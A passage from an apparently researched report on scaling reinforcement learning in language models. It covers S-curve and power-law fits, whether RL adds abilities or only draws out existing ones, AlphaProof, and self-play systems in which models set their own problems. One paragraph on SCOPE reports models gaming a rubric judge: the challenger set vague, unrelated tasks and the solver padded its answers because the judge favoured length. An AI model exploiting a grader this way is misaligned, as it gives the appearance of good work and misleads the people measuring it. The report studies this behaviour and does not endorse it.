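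Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for every RL environment. They had to leave out the 10^14 FLOP results from their Craftax fit because of the reversal. A forecaster with only those results and the ones at 3 × 10^14 FLOP would have concluded that larger networks were a mistake.

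## Experiments on how reinforcement learning scales in language models

The agents in Starpilot and Craftax started with random behaviour. A language model starts RL with everything it learned in pretraining, so it may improve along quite a different curve. Since 2025 several groups have measured that curve, mostly with mathematics problems. Their results show how soon the gains from RL level off, and are also used in a dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably.

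### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out whether short RL runs can predict the results of long ones. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.) Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. Its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, closely followed an S-shaped curve:

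pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that performance approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around M.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, so it can gain at most 40 points. The table shows what the formula gives when B is 1, except in the last column, where B is 1.92, the value for the standard run in Khatri and colleagues' final recipe.

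| RL compute | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 1.92 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hundredth of the midpoint | 1% | 20.4% | under 0.1% |
| One tenth of the midpoint | 9% | 23.6% | 1% |
| The midpoint | 50% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 10 times the midpoint | 91% | 56.4% | 99% |
| 100 times the midpoint | 99% | 59.6% | over 99.9% |

With B at 1, the pass rate rises 16.4 points from a tenth of the midpoint to the midpoint, and another 16.4 points from there to ten times the midpoint. Anyone who tested the model only at those three scales would see perfect log-linear returns and forecast a pass rate of about 73% at 100 times the midpoint, but the model would reach only 59.6%.

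When the curve is steeper, the same gains take a smaller increase in compute. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, but only about 10 times as much if B is 1.92. A developer who made that tenfold increase within a few months would get most of the possible gain from RL in those months and very little from the next tenfold increase, so the rise in capability would happen only once. The toy model of the overhang assumed log-linear returns over a hundredfold increase in compute, which now looks generous for a single recipe and a single pretrained model. The steepness is uncertain, though, because scores early in a run are erratic and Khatri and colleagues mostly ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours when they fitted their curves.

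To test the formula, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had used for its RL-only model, though on newer chips. They fitted the curve to scores from the first half of the run, and it accurately predicted the scores in the second half. But according to their fitted constants, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end, so the test covered only the flat end of the curve.

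The test was still informative, because a power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, would have failed it. A power law fitted to the same early scores predicted a ceiling of 100%, or 74% if the first 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The S-curve correctly predicted in both cases that the model would level off near 65%.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the RL recipe. Khatri and colleagues reran the published recipes of DeepSeek and three other groups, and all four did worse than ScaleRL, a recipe they assembled from existing techniques. DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers ran past the length limit.

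Some of the changes that raised the ceiling were mundane. In an early version of the recipe, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that write answers and the chips that update the model use different software, and small rounding differences between them had been corrupting the training signal. The choice of training rule also mattered a lot. But when Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling barely moved and the runs mainly became slower. This suggests that sound recipes may have similar ceilings, and that low ceilings may come from recipes that break down.

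Bigger changes to the set-up raised the ceiling of the finished recipe too:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| 2,048 answers per training step instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

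Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two points of each other, so the gains from longer answers and larger steps are real but modest. Using the larger model made the most difference. It surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

Early scores are a poor guide to which method will eventually perform best. After 2,542 GPU-hours, the standard run had made half of its possible gain and the run with longer answers only about 6%, yet the run with longer answers eventually scored higher. Forecasters who look for the next important method in small experiments will therefore sometimes dismiss it. Developers will too, which is one way an overhang could build up in a well-funded field.

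The supply of problems can also limit the gains. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how a developer should divide RL compute among three things:

compute = problems per step × answers per problem × number of steps

With a larger budget, it helped to have the model write more answers to each problem, but only up to a point. On the easier problems, 512 answers per problem still worked best when the researchers tried 2,048. They expect such a limit whenever the pretrained model and the set of problems stay fixed. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the limit was lower, and 512 answers per problem made the model overfit, meaning that it did worse on new problems. A developer can raise this kind of limit by finding more problems or by having the model write its own.

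Problems can be reused many times, however. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times they used each problem. Using each problem 25 times did no visible harm, but overfitting was clear at 100.

### Power laws and straight lines

Tan and colleagues fitted a different curve. They trained 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure was the error rate on 500 held-out problems, and it followed a power law:

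log(error rate) = E − k × log(compute)

E and k are constants for each model. If k were 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the error rate by about 21%. A model that got 60% of the problems wrong would get 48% wrong after one tenfold increase and 38% wrong after two. The gains shrink slowly, and the error rate can eventually approach zero.

The value of k rises with the size of the model:

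k = K ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

Here N is the number of parameters, K is the limit that k approaches as N grows, and N₀ is the number of parameters at which k is half of K. Larger models therefore learn more from each tenfold increase in compute, but with diminishing returns. The improvement was small beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model gets more training steps from the same compute. Curves fitted to the models up to 32 billion predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion model well. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, although they scored lower than Qwen models of similar size.

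The power law and the S-curve can't both hold at very large scales. They probably describe different stages of the same process, since Tan and colleagues place the steady learning they observed within a period of rapid improvement, and Khatri and colleagues continued their largest runs far past that period.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well an S-curve can be distinguished from a straight line. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and fitted both curves to its results against the logarithm of compute. Both fit almost perfectly. They then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a second copy, trained on mathematics and code, began to level off as the S-curve predicted.

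A straight line on a logarithmic axis, like the one OpenAI published for o1, is therefore what a developer would see in the middle of an S-curve. It is good evidence that returns have held so far, but little evidence of how many more tenfold increases in compute will keep improving performance.

### Gains outside mathematics

If RL on mathematics also improved other abilities, a developer could cause a broad jump in capability using only problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The experiments suggest that RL on mathematics doesn't reliably improve other abilities. Tan and colleagues found that it improved scores on other mathematics tests, from schoolbook exercises to AIME problems, but barely changed scores in coding and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

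Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to a Qwen model and to one of Google's Gemma models. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding code to the Qwen model's training raised its coding scores, but not all of its other scores. Forecasts of further progress were much less accurate for coding and planning than for mathematics.

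Narrow training can erode a model's other skills even within mathematics. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that a model trained only on problems it had failed 128 times in a row lost the ability to solve many easy ones. Mixing in easier problems mostly prevented this.

Training directly on several domains works better. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, its scores in both followed S-curves, with ceilings of 59.5% for mathematics and 61.5% for code. So a broad jump in capability would probably require good tasks and automatic checks in many fields.

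### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

The best-known argument that RL adds little comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

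pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it is almost certain to solve all ten. Suppose that after RL it solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises to 40% because it is more reliable on the eight, but its pass@256 falls to 80% because it can no longer solve the other two.

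Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on new problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a standard set of easier problems.

| RL steps | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
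| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a model trained with RL solved 19, and the model it started from solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of coding problems, the original model solved four that the RL model didn't, and the RL model solved one that the original didn't.

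A model can get the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand. They checked the hardest questions that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 questions, and the RL model to 23 of 25. A further test found that the original model would have been likely to write the RL model's answers anyway, but it used only two problems, so it is weak evidence.

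These results fit the rule that RL can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Yue and colleagues point out that language allows so many possible answers that a model must rely on its pretraining to produce anything sensible. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise performance however many attempts the model was given.

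If Yue and colleagues are right, the pretrained model limits how far RL can go. RL could train a model to do on its first attempt what it can already do once in 256 attempts, but would then stop improving it. Further progress would need a better pretrained model, which today means more or better human data, or a stronger model to imitate. That would be a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's prediction that experience will take AI beyond what people know.

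This is a smaller problem for the idea of a sudden jump. First-attempt scores on MATH500 more than doubled in 150 steps, and most users see only the first attempt. A person who needs a correct answer usually can't pick it out of 256 attempts unless a test or proof checker can do it for them. With RL, that search happens in a single training run instead of every time someone uses the model. A large gap also remains, since Yue and colleagues' models after RL still scored more than 40 points lower on the first attempt at the competition problems than the original model did with 256 attempts.

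### The replies

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project described by Khatri and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Its researchers reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of the original. Yue and colleagues stopped their longest controlled run at 450 steps and left open whether a model given more RL would eventually overtake the original. They saw pass@k improve slightly when the model wrote 32 answers to each problem instead of 8.

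Later evidence is divided. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RL lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding. Cai and colleagues also tried adding a little help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that a model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, and trained it on the teacher's solutions. RL followed, and the average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the original models.

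That result shows that a small amount of imitation may be enough to restart progress, but it does not refute Yue and colleagues, since the new ideas came from the teacher. It is a better precedent for the mixed recipes that developers already use than for learning from experience alone.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL can either widen or narrow a model's coverage, the range of problems it solves. Mathematics training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024 on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task that their Qwen model could almost never do, the same mathematics training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Large gains in coverage tended to occur where the original model's coverage was very low.

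They also sorted the models' solutions by method. Across 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different methods per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. Yet 12.7% of its answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a binary search, which is much faster. These methods may not have been new to the model, since a method that it used 10% of the time would still be missing from 16 answers nearly one time in five.

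No number of attempts can fully settle the question, because a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 10%, so most tests would count the problem as beyond it. If RL raised its success rate to one in 100, its pass@1024 would be over 99.9%. RL would appear to have created a new ability, although it had only made an existing behaviour more common.

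More compute lets RL find and reinforce rarer behaviours. With 16 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's training, a success that happens once in 10,000 attempts will turn up in about one group in 600. With 512 answers, it will turn up in about one in 20. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that on hard problems, writing more answers per problem helped models solve new ones. This took a lot of compute, much of which went to problems where every answer failed. On the very hardest set, the average score fell even as the model solved more problems at least once. A developer with a hundred times more RL compute could therefore probably get past the limits that Yue and colleagues measured, but each new ability would take a lot of compute.

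### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

The clearest evidence on how training on human data and RL interact comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced the whole process of training a language model at a small scale. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on example lines of play, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of a puzzle right.

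Pretraining largely determined what RL could achieve. Models that predicted human moves better before RL solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. They also improved faster during RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text before RL.

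On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed during RL, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

In the chess experiments, the gain from RL grew with the amount of pretraining, whereas the toy model of the overhang assumed that s, the gain from RL compute relative to pretraining compute, was constant. This supports the idea that developers did little RL because it improved models little until pretrained models were good enough. It also means that a developer who had used up the gains from RL on one model could get more from a better pretrained one.

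The best division of compute shifted in the same direction. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of the best budget rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In the toy model, the best ratio of RL to pretraining compute equals s, so these shares correspond to a rise in s from about 0.05 to 0.5. With s at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in RL compute would put a developer about 1.7 years ahead of the old trend. Tiny chess models are a poor basis for estimating s in the largest language models, but they suggest that s was lower in the past.

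## Language models that train on problems they set themselves

AlphaZero could learn without human games because its search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and because self-play kept supplying games at the right level. Researchers first gave language models a version of the search, using problems that people had written. Since 2025, they have also trained models to write the problems.

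A developer who wants to scale up RL quickly needs many more tasks that can be checked automatically. Major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on such tasks, according to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A model that wrote good tasks for itself would remove one of the main obstacles to a fast switch to learning from experience.

### Sampling, checking and retraining

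Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced the name expert iteration in 2017 for a program that learned the board game Hex with the help of tree search. With a language model, researchers can replace the tree search with repeated sampling:

1. The model writes many answers to each problem.
2. A program keeps the answers that pass a check, such as a match with the known result.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the answers that passed.
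4. The improved model starts again on the same problems.

Suppose the model writes 32 answers to each problem. If each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, the model will almost certainly produce a correct one to learn from. If each answer has a 1% chance, the model has a 28% chance of producing a correct one. Each round should therefore bring some harder problems within reach.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues used this loop in 2022 in a method called STaR. For problems that the model always failed, they showed it the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as if it had produced it without seeing the answer. They repeated the loop until the score stopped rising. A model with 6 billion parameters went from 36.6% to 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge.

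The gains ended sooner with ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied to larger models in 2023. Scores on the training problems rose with every round, but scores on new mathematics problems improved little after the first round, and coding scores fell in the second. Singh's team suspected overfitting. Both methods used a fixed set of problems with human answers, so a model could keep getting better at those problems without getting better at mathematics.

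### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from complete. A tree search tries the most promising tactics, and Lean returns the new state after each one.

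The program loses one point for each tactic it uses, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts, which encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. For example, if a goal splits into parts that need 4 and 7 tactics, the state is worth −7, not −11.

Self-play cannot supply the theorems to prove. A Go program can reach every position by playing from the empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position. DeepMind therefore collected about 1 million problems written in ordinary language and used a version of its Gemini language model to translate them into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of many problems. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could learn from any valid statement by proving or disproving it.

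AlphaProof relied on human data more than Silver and Sutton's account suggests. Before RL began, DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. AlphaProof then generated its own proofs, but its million source problems came from natural-language mathematics.

AlphaProof's main RL run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. AlphaZero's full Go run took about 65,000 TPU-days, on much older and slower chips. AlphaProof could keep learning after its main run. For a hard problem, a language model wrote large numbers of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those before trying the original again. The table shows the share of problems it solved in two sets it had not trained on.

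| Average compute per problem | Method | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam (undergraduate contest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the top row to the bottom, compute rises 360,000-fold, or 5.6 orders of magnitude. Scores rise by about 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute on the Olympiad problems and 5 points on the Putnam problems. The returns are log-linear over this very wide range, but the method uses a lot of compute because DeepMind must spend it on variants again for every new problem.

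Formal proving did jump on miniF2F, a set of secondary-school competition problems. The provers that Hubert and colleagues list from before July 2024 scored 36.6%, 41.0% and 43.4%, while AlphaProof scored 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem. DeepMind had corrected some of the problems, but this probably explains little of the 53-point gap. AlphaProof's large lead on this test was short-lived, because two other groups reached 80.7% and 88.9% before DeepMind published its results in November 2025. Their systems solved only 1.6% and 5.3% of the Putnam problems, however. AlphaProof's training was beyond the means of most academic groups, so this is another large jump in a field where few people had used much compute.

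At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. People first translated the problems into the formal language Lean. Each solution then took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

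AlphaProof was weakest at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. It solved 20.3% of the past Olympiad problems in that field, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure whether a new concept is useful.

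### Models that write the problems too

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does RL without human-written problems. One language model both proposes and solves the problems. To propose one, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. To solve one, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. The system rejects proposals that crash, use risky packages or give different results on two runs. The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input.

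The proposer also needs a reward, or it could go on writing trivial problems. Zhao and colleagues had the solver attempt each problem several times and rewarded the proposer with 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded. The proposer got nothing if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

R-Zero, also from 2025, trains two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, on questions in ordinary language. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give its reward as

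challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |share of successes − ½| − a penalty for repetition

No program can check the answers to such questions, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Agent0, another system from 2025, uses a similar pair of models and lets the solver run code.

SCOPE extends the idea to open-ended tasks such as summaries and plans, as Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, explain. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same article and writes a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The solver never sees the article and must search for what it needs, and then the frozen copy marks its answer. SCOPE rewards moderate difficulty in the same way as R-Zero, using the average mark in place of the share of successes. Leaving out small extra terms, the rewards are:

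| Solver's success | Absolute Zero | R-Zero and SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero trains its proposer to favour problems that the solver can only just solve. This is safe as long as Python supplies the answers, but it would be risky if a majority vote supplied them.

In SPADE, the model designs a whole environment, a Python program that simulates a small game or a set of software tools and responds to each action. It also writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer. The solver then plays with and without the hint, and the difference between its two average scores is the designer's "regret" reward. In one environment the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is zero if the solver always wins without the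 hint or never wins even with it. Regret made up 40% of the reward, and the rest rewarded environments that the solver won 40% to 60% of the time.

Each of these systems improved its starting model. The table also shows how the same starting model scored after researchers trained it on tasks that people made or collected. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so scores are comparable only within a row.

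| System | Starting model | What decides if an answer is right | Before | After | With human-made tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | Python | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 (57,000 problems) |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B | Majority vote | 49.9 | 53.7 | 56.0 (232,000 questions from the web) |
| SPADE | Qwen3-30B | Programs written by the model | 50.2 | 58.3 | 53.0 (400 hand-built environments) |
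| SCOPE | Qwen3-8B | Rubrics from a frozen copy | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 (about 9,000 prompts) |

Self-made tasks did about as well as human ones, worse in two comparisons and better in two. SCOPE also beat the human prompts on Qwen2.5-7B but lost on a third model, by 38.5 to 39.0. Absolute Zero's best result with a 7-billion-parameter model, 50.4, came from a version of Qwen already specialised in coding. This model had a higher average across coding and mathematics than every model of its size that Zhao and colleagues compared it with, but in mathematics alone it scored 39.1, against 45.8 for the best model trained on human problems.

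SPADE's gains also varied widely by task and were again largest on tasks built much like its training environments. Its 30-billion-parameter model gained only 1.3 and 0.9 points on two years of AIME problems, but 14 to 18 points on three sets of procedurally generated puzzles that resemble its training games. A separate run on simulated software tools raised the same model's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 62.0 to 75.9.

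Models trained with "zero data" still depend on human data. All of these models had already been pretrained on human text, and several had been trained further on human examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their method in *CPMöbius* "data-free", but they first trained the problem-writing model on 4,000 selected problems. They also based its reward on changes in the solver's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions. The method raised a mathematics model's average score by 4.9 points, partly because of those human-written questions.

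The two systems that check answers by running programs improved larger models more. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. SPADE added 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.1 at 30 billion. The other two systems improved smaller or weaker models more. R-Zero added 6.3 points to a 4-billion-parameter model but only 3.8 to an 8-billion one, and SCOPE added 10.4 points to the weakest of its three starting models and 5.4 to the strongest. These few comparisons can't show how well such methods would work on the largest models, and even AlphaProof, which had by far the most compute, used only a small network.

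### When no program knows the answer

A majority vote is a poor substitute for a proof checker. Suppose the solver writes ten answers to a question, of which three are right, four share the same mistake, and the rest differ. The vote rewards the four wrong answers and penalises the three right ones, so training makes the mistake more common. A correct answer that appears once in twenty attempts will nearly always lose the vote, though RL could amplify such rare successes with a real check. R-Zero makes this problem worse by rewarding its challenger most for questions on which only about half of the answers agree.

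Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, reduced the problem by dropping questions whose two most common answers had similar shares of the vote. They also used a separate small model to diagnose the solver's mistakes and steer new questions towards them. On the Qwen3-8B model, their system averaged 57.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.8 for R-Zero and the 56.0 that Yu and colleagues report for training on 232,000 web questions. Human questions are therefore not always necessary for progress at this scale. But the diagnostic model had learned from people, and on a 4-billion-parameter model the same method scored slightly lower than training on the web questions.

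Rubrics make it possible to grade questions that have no single correct answer, but the model can exploit them. Kwan and colleagues found that without extra checks, the challenger learned to set vague tasks unrelated to the source article, and the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to prefer them. They had to filter the tasks and penalize length. They also found that the judge had more difficulty writing good rubrics than applying them.

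SCOPE's gains shrank as training went on. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 6.5 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.8 in the third, and the gain for the third model in the study fell from 5.1 points to 0.6. Three short rounds are not enough to show a ceiling. But the judge never improves, so it may become unreliable once the solver is much better than the model they both started from.

Another AI model marked the open-ended answers in SCOPE's final tests, so those scores partly reflect that model's biases. SCOPE also raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on factual questions with known answers from 45.9 to 59.7. This gain is better evidence of a real improvement, though probably more in searching for facts than in judgement.

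The available checks on legal advice or a business plan are slow, expensive or easy to fool. Current systems can learn something from imperfect checks, but none has shown the long, steady improvement that AlphaZero got from perfect ones.

### Running out of new problems

Systems that write their own tasks also tend to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues gave SPADE's designer a fresh sample of mathematical and scientific documents to work from in each round. When they took the documents away, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A measure of variety, where 1 means every environment is different, fell from 0.68 to 0.04. The model's best average score was 53.5, compared with 58.3 for the full system, and its scores on some benchmarks later fell below their starting values.

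In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the documents but stopped training the designer and removed its record of earlier environments. The best average score was 40.5, almost ten points below the untrained model. A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, gave 53.0. So a stronger model's tasks helped, but less than tasks that changed with the solver.

R-Zero and Absolute Zero also often level off early, and Yu and colleagues warn that their performance can decline. Yu and colleagues say this happens because a model that trains on its own output reinforces its own mistakes, and because its questions drift towards what it already knows. In an example from Wei and colleagues, added story details made the questions longer but no harder to reason about.

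Yu and colleagues addressed this with a small amount of human data, showing the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and mixing such questions into the solver's training. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 with 5% of the web questions (about 11,600), slightly more than with all 232,000. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 with the same share, well below its 54.3 with the full set. These results, along with SPADE's need for documents, suggest that self-play can cut the human data developers need for RL by a large factor but not yet eliminate it.

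Unlike a Go program that plays against itself, a problem-writing model has no opponent that improves automatically. Researchers have to design a reward that keeps the problems at the right difficulty, and these rewards work only partly. Even late in SPADE's best run, only about a third of the environment budget went to tasks that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues add that the designer cannot write environments more complex than its underlying model can express.

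It is easy to generate hard problems. A program can instantly multiply two very large primes, for example, and the solver would have no practical way to recover them from the product. It is harder to find problems that teach something useful elsewhere. Any position in Go is useful practice because the goal is to win at Go, but when the goal is general ability, rewarding difficulty alone may lead the model to practice obscure mathematics with little use elsewhere.

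### Starting from random networks

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to do without human data from the start. They began with two small networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language, and a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any program, turns each one into a sequence of bytes. The learner practises predicting the next byte, as a language model does in pretraining, except that no person wrote the data.

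The first idea was to reward the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest to predict and teach the learner nothing. The reward instead depends on how well the parameter change that a new sequence would cause lines up with the direction in which the learner's parameters have moved over the second half of its training so far. A sequence that the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and random noise causes changes that don't line up with earlier progress. The generator gets the highest reward for sequences that build on something the learner has recently shown it can learn.

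Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these turned up in 164 million programs drawn at random.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on data it had never seen, including web text, images, speech and DNA. Its loss followed a power law:

loss = E + A × compute^(−α)

E is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants for each type of data. For web text α was 0.123, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the distance to the floor by about 25%. Published values of α for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or cuts of 10% to 20%. The web text α was also higher than published values for images and speech, but lower than those for code and formal mathematics.

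These slopes are impressive, but the losses themselves are very high. Loss is measured in bits per byte, and a model that gives all 256 possible bytes the same chance has a loss of 8. Four self-play models with 1 million parameters each, working together, had a loss of 5.34 on web text. A program that used only the frequency of each character in English would have a loss a little under 5, and large pretrained language models have a loss of about 1. The larger self-play models, with up to about 25 million parameters, did better, but models trained without any text still predict it far worse than models trained on it.

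More compute cannot fully close the gap, because self-play can teach general patterns, such as repetition, nesting and counting, but not the spelling of a word or the date of a battle. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and say that they must come from the world. In their model of scaling, this missing information raises the floor E, so self-play may not catch up with ordinary pretraining even if it has a good exponent.

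They see self-play as a possible complement to human data. A 24-million-parameter network trained by self-play needed 320 million tokens to converge when they continued training it on real recordings, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images the figures were 421 million and 588 million. But the advantage in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the self-play run itself had used 34 billion tokens, about 200 times as many as it saved on the recordings. That would be worthwhile only if real data were very scarce or if one self-play run could help many later models.

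By the usual rule of thumb, the largest learner used about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. DeepSeek used roughly two million times as much to pretrain its larger 2026 model, so self-play pretraining has a great deal of unused compute available, as the overhang argument requires. If the slope for text held over the next six orders of magnitude, scaling up would close about four fifths of the remaining distance to the floor. The model would have a very good grasp of pattern and structure but would still need human text to learn what words mean.

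## How much compute and infrastructure could be moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning

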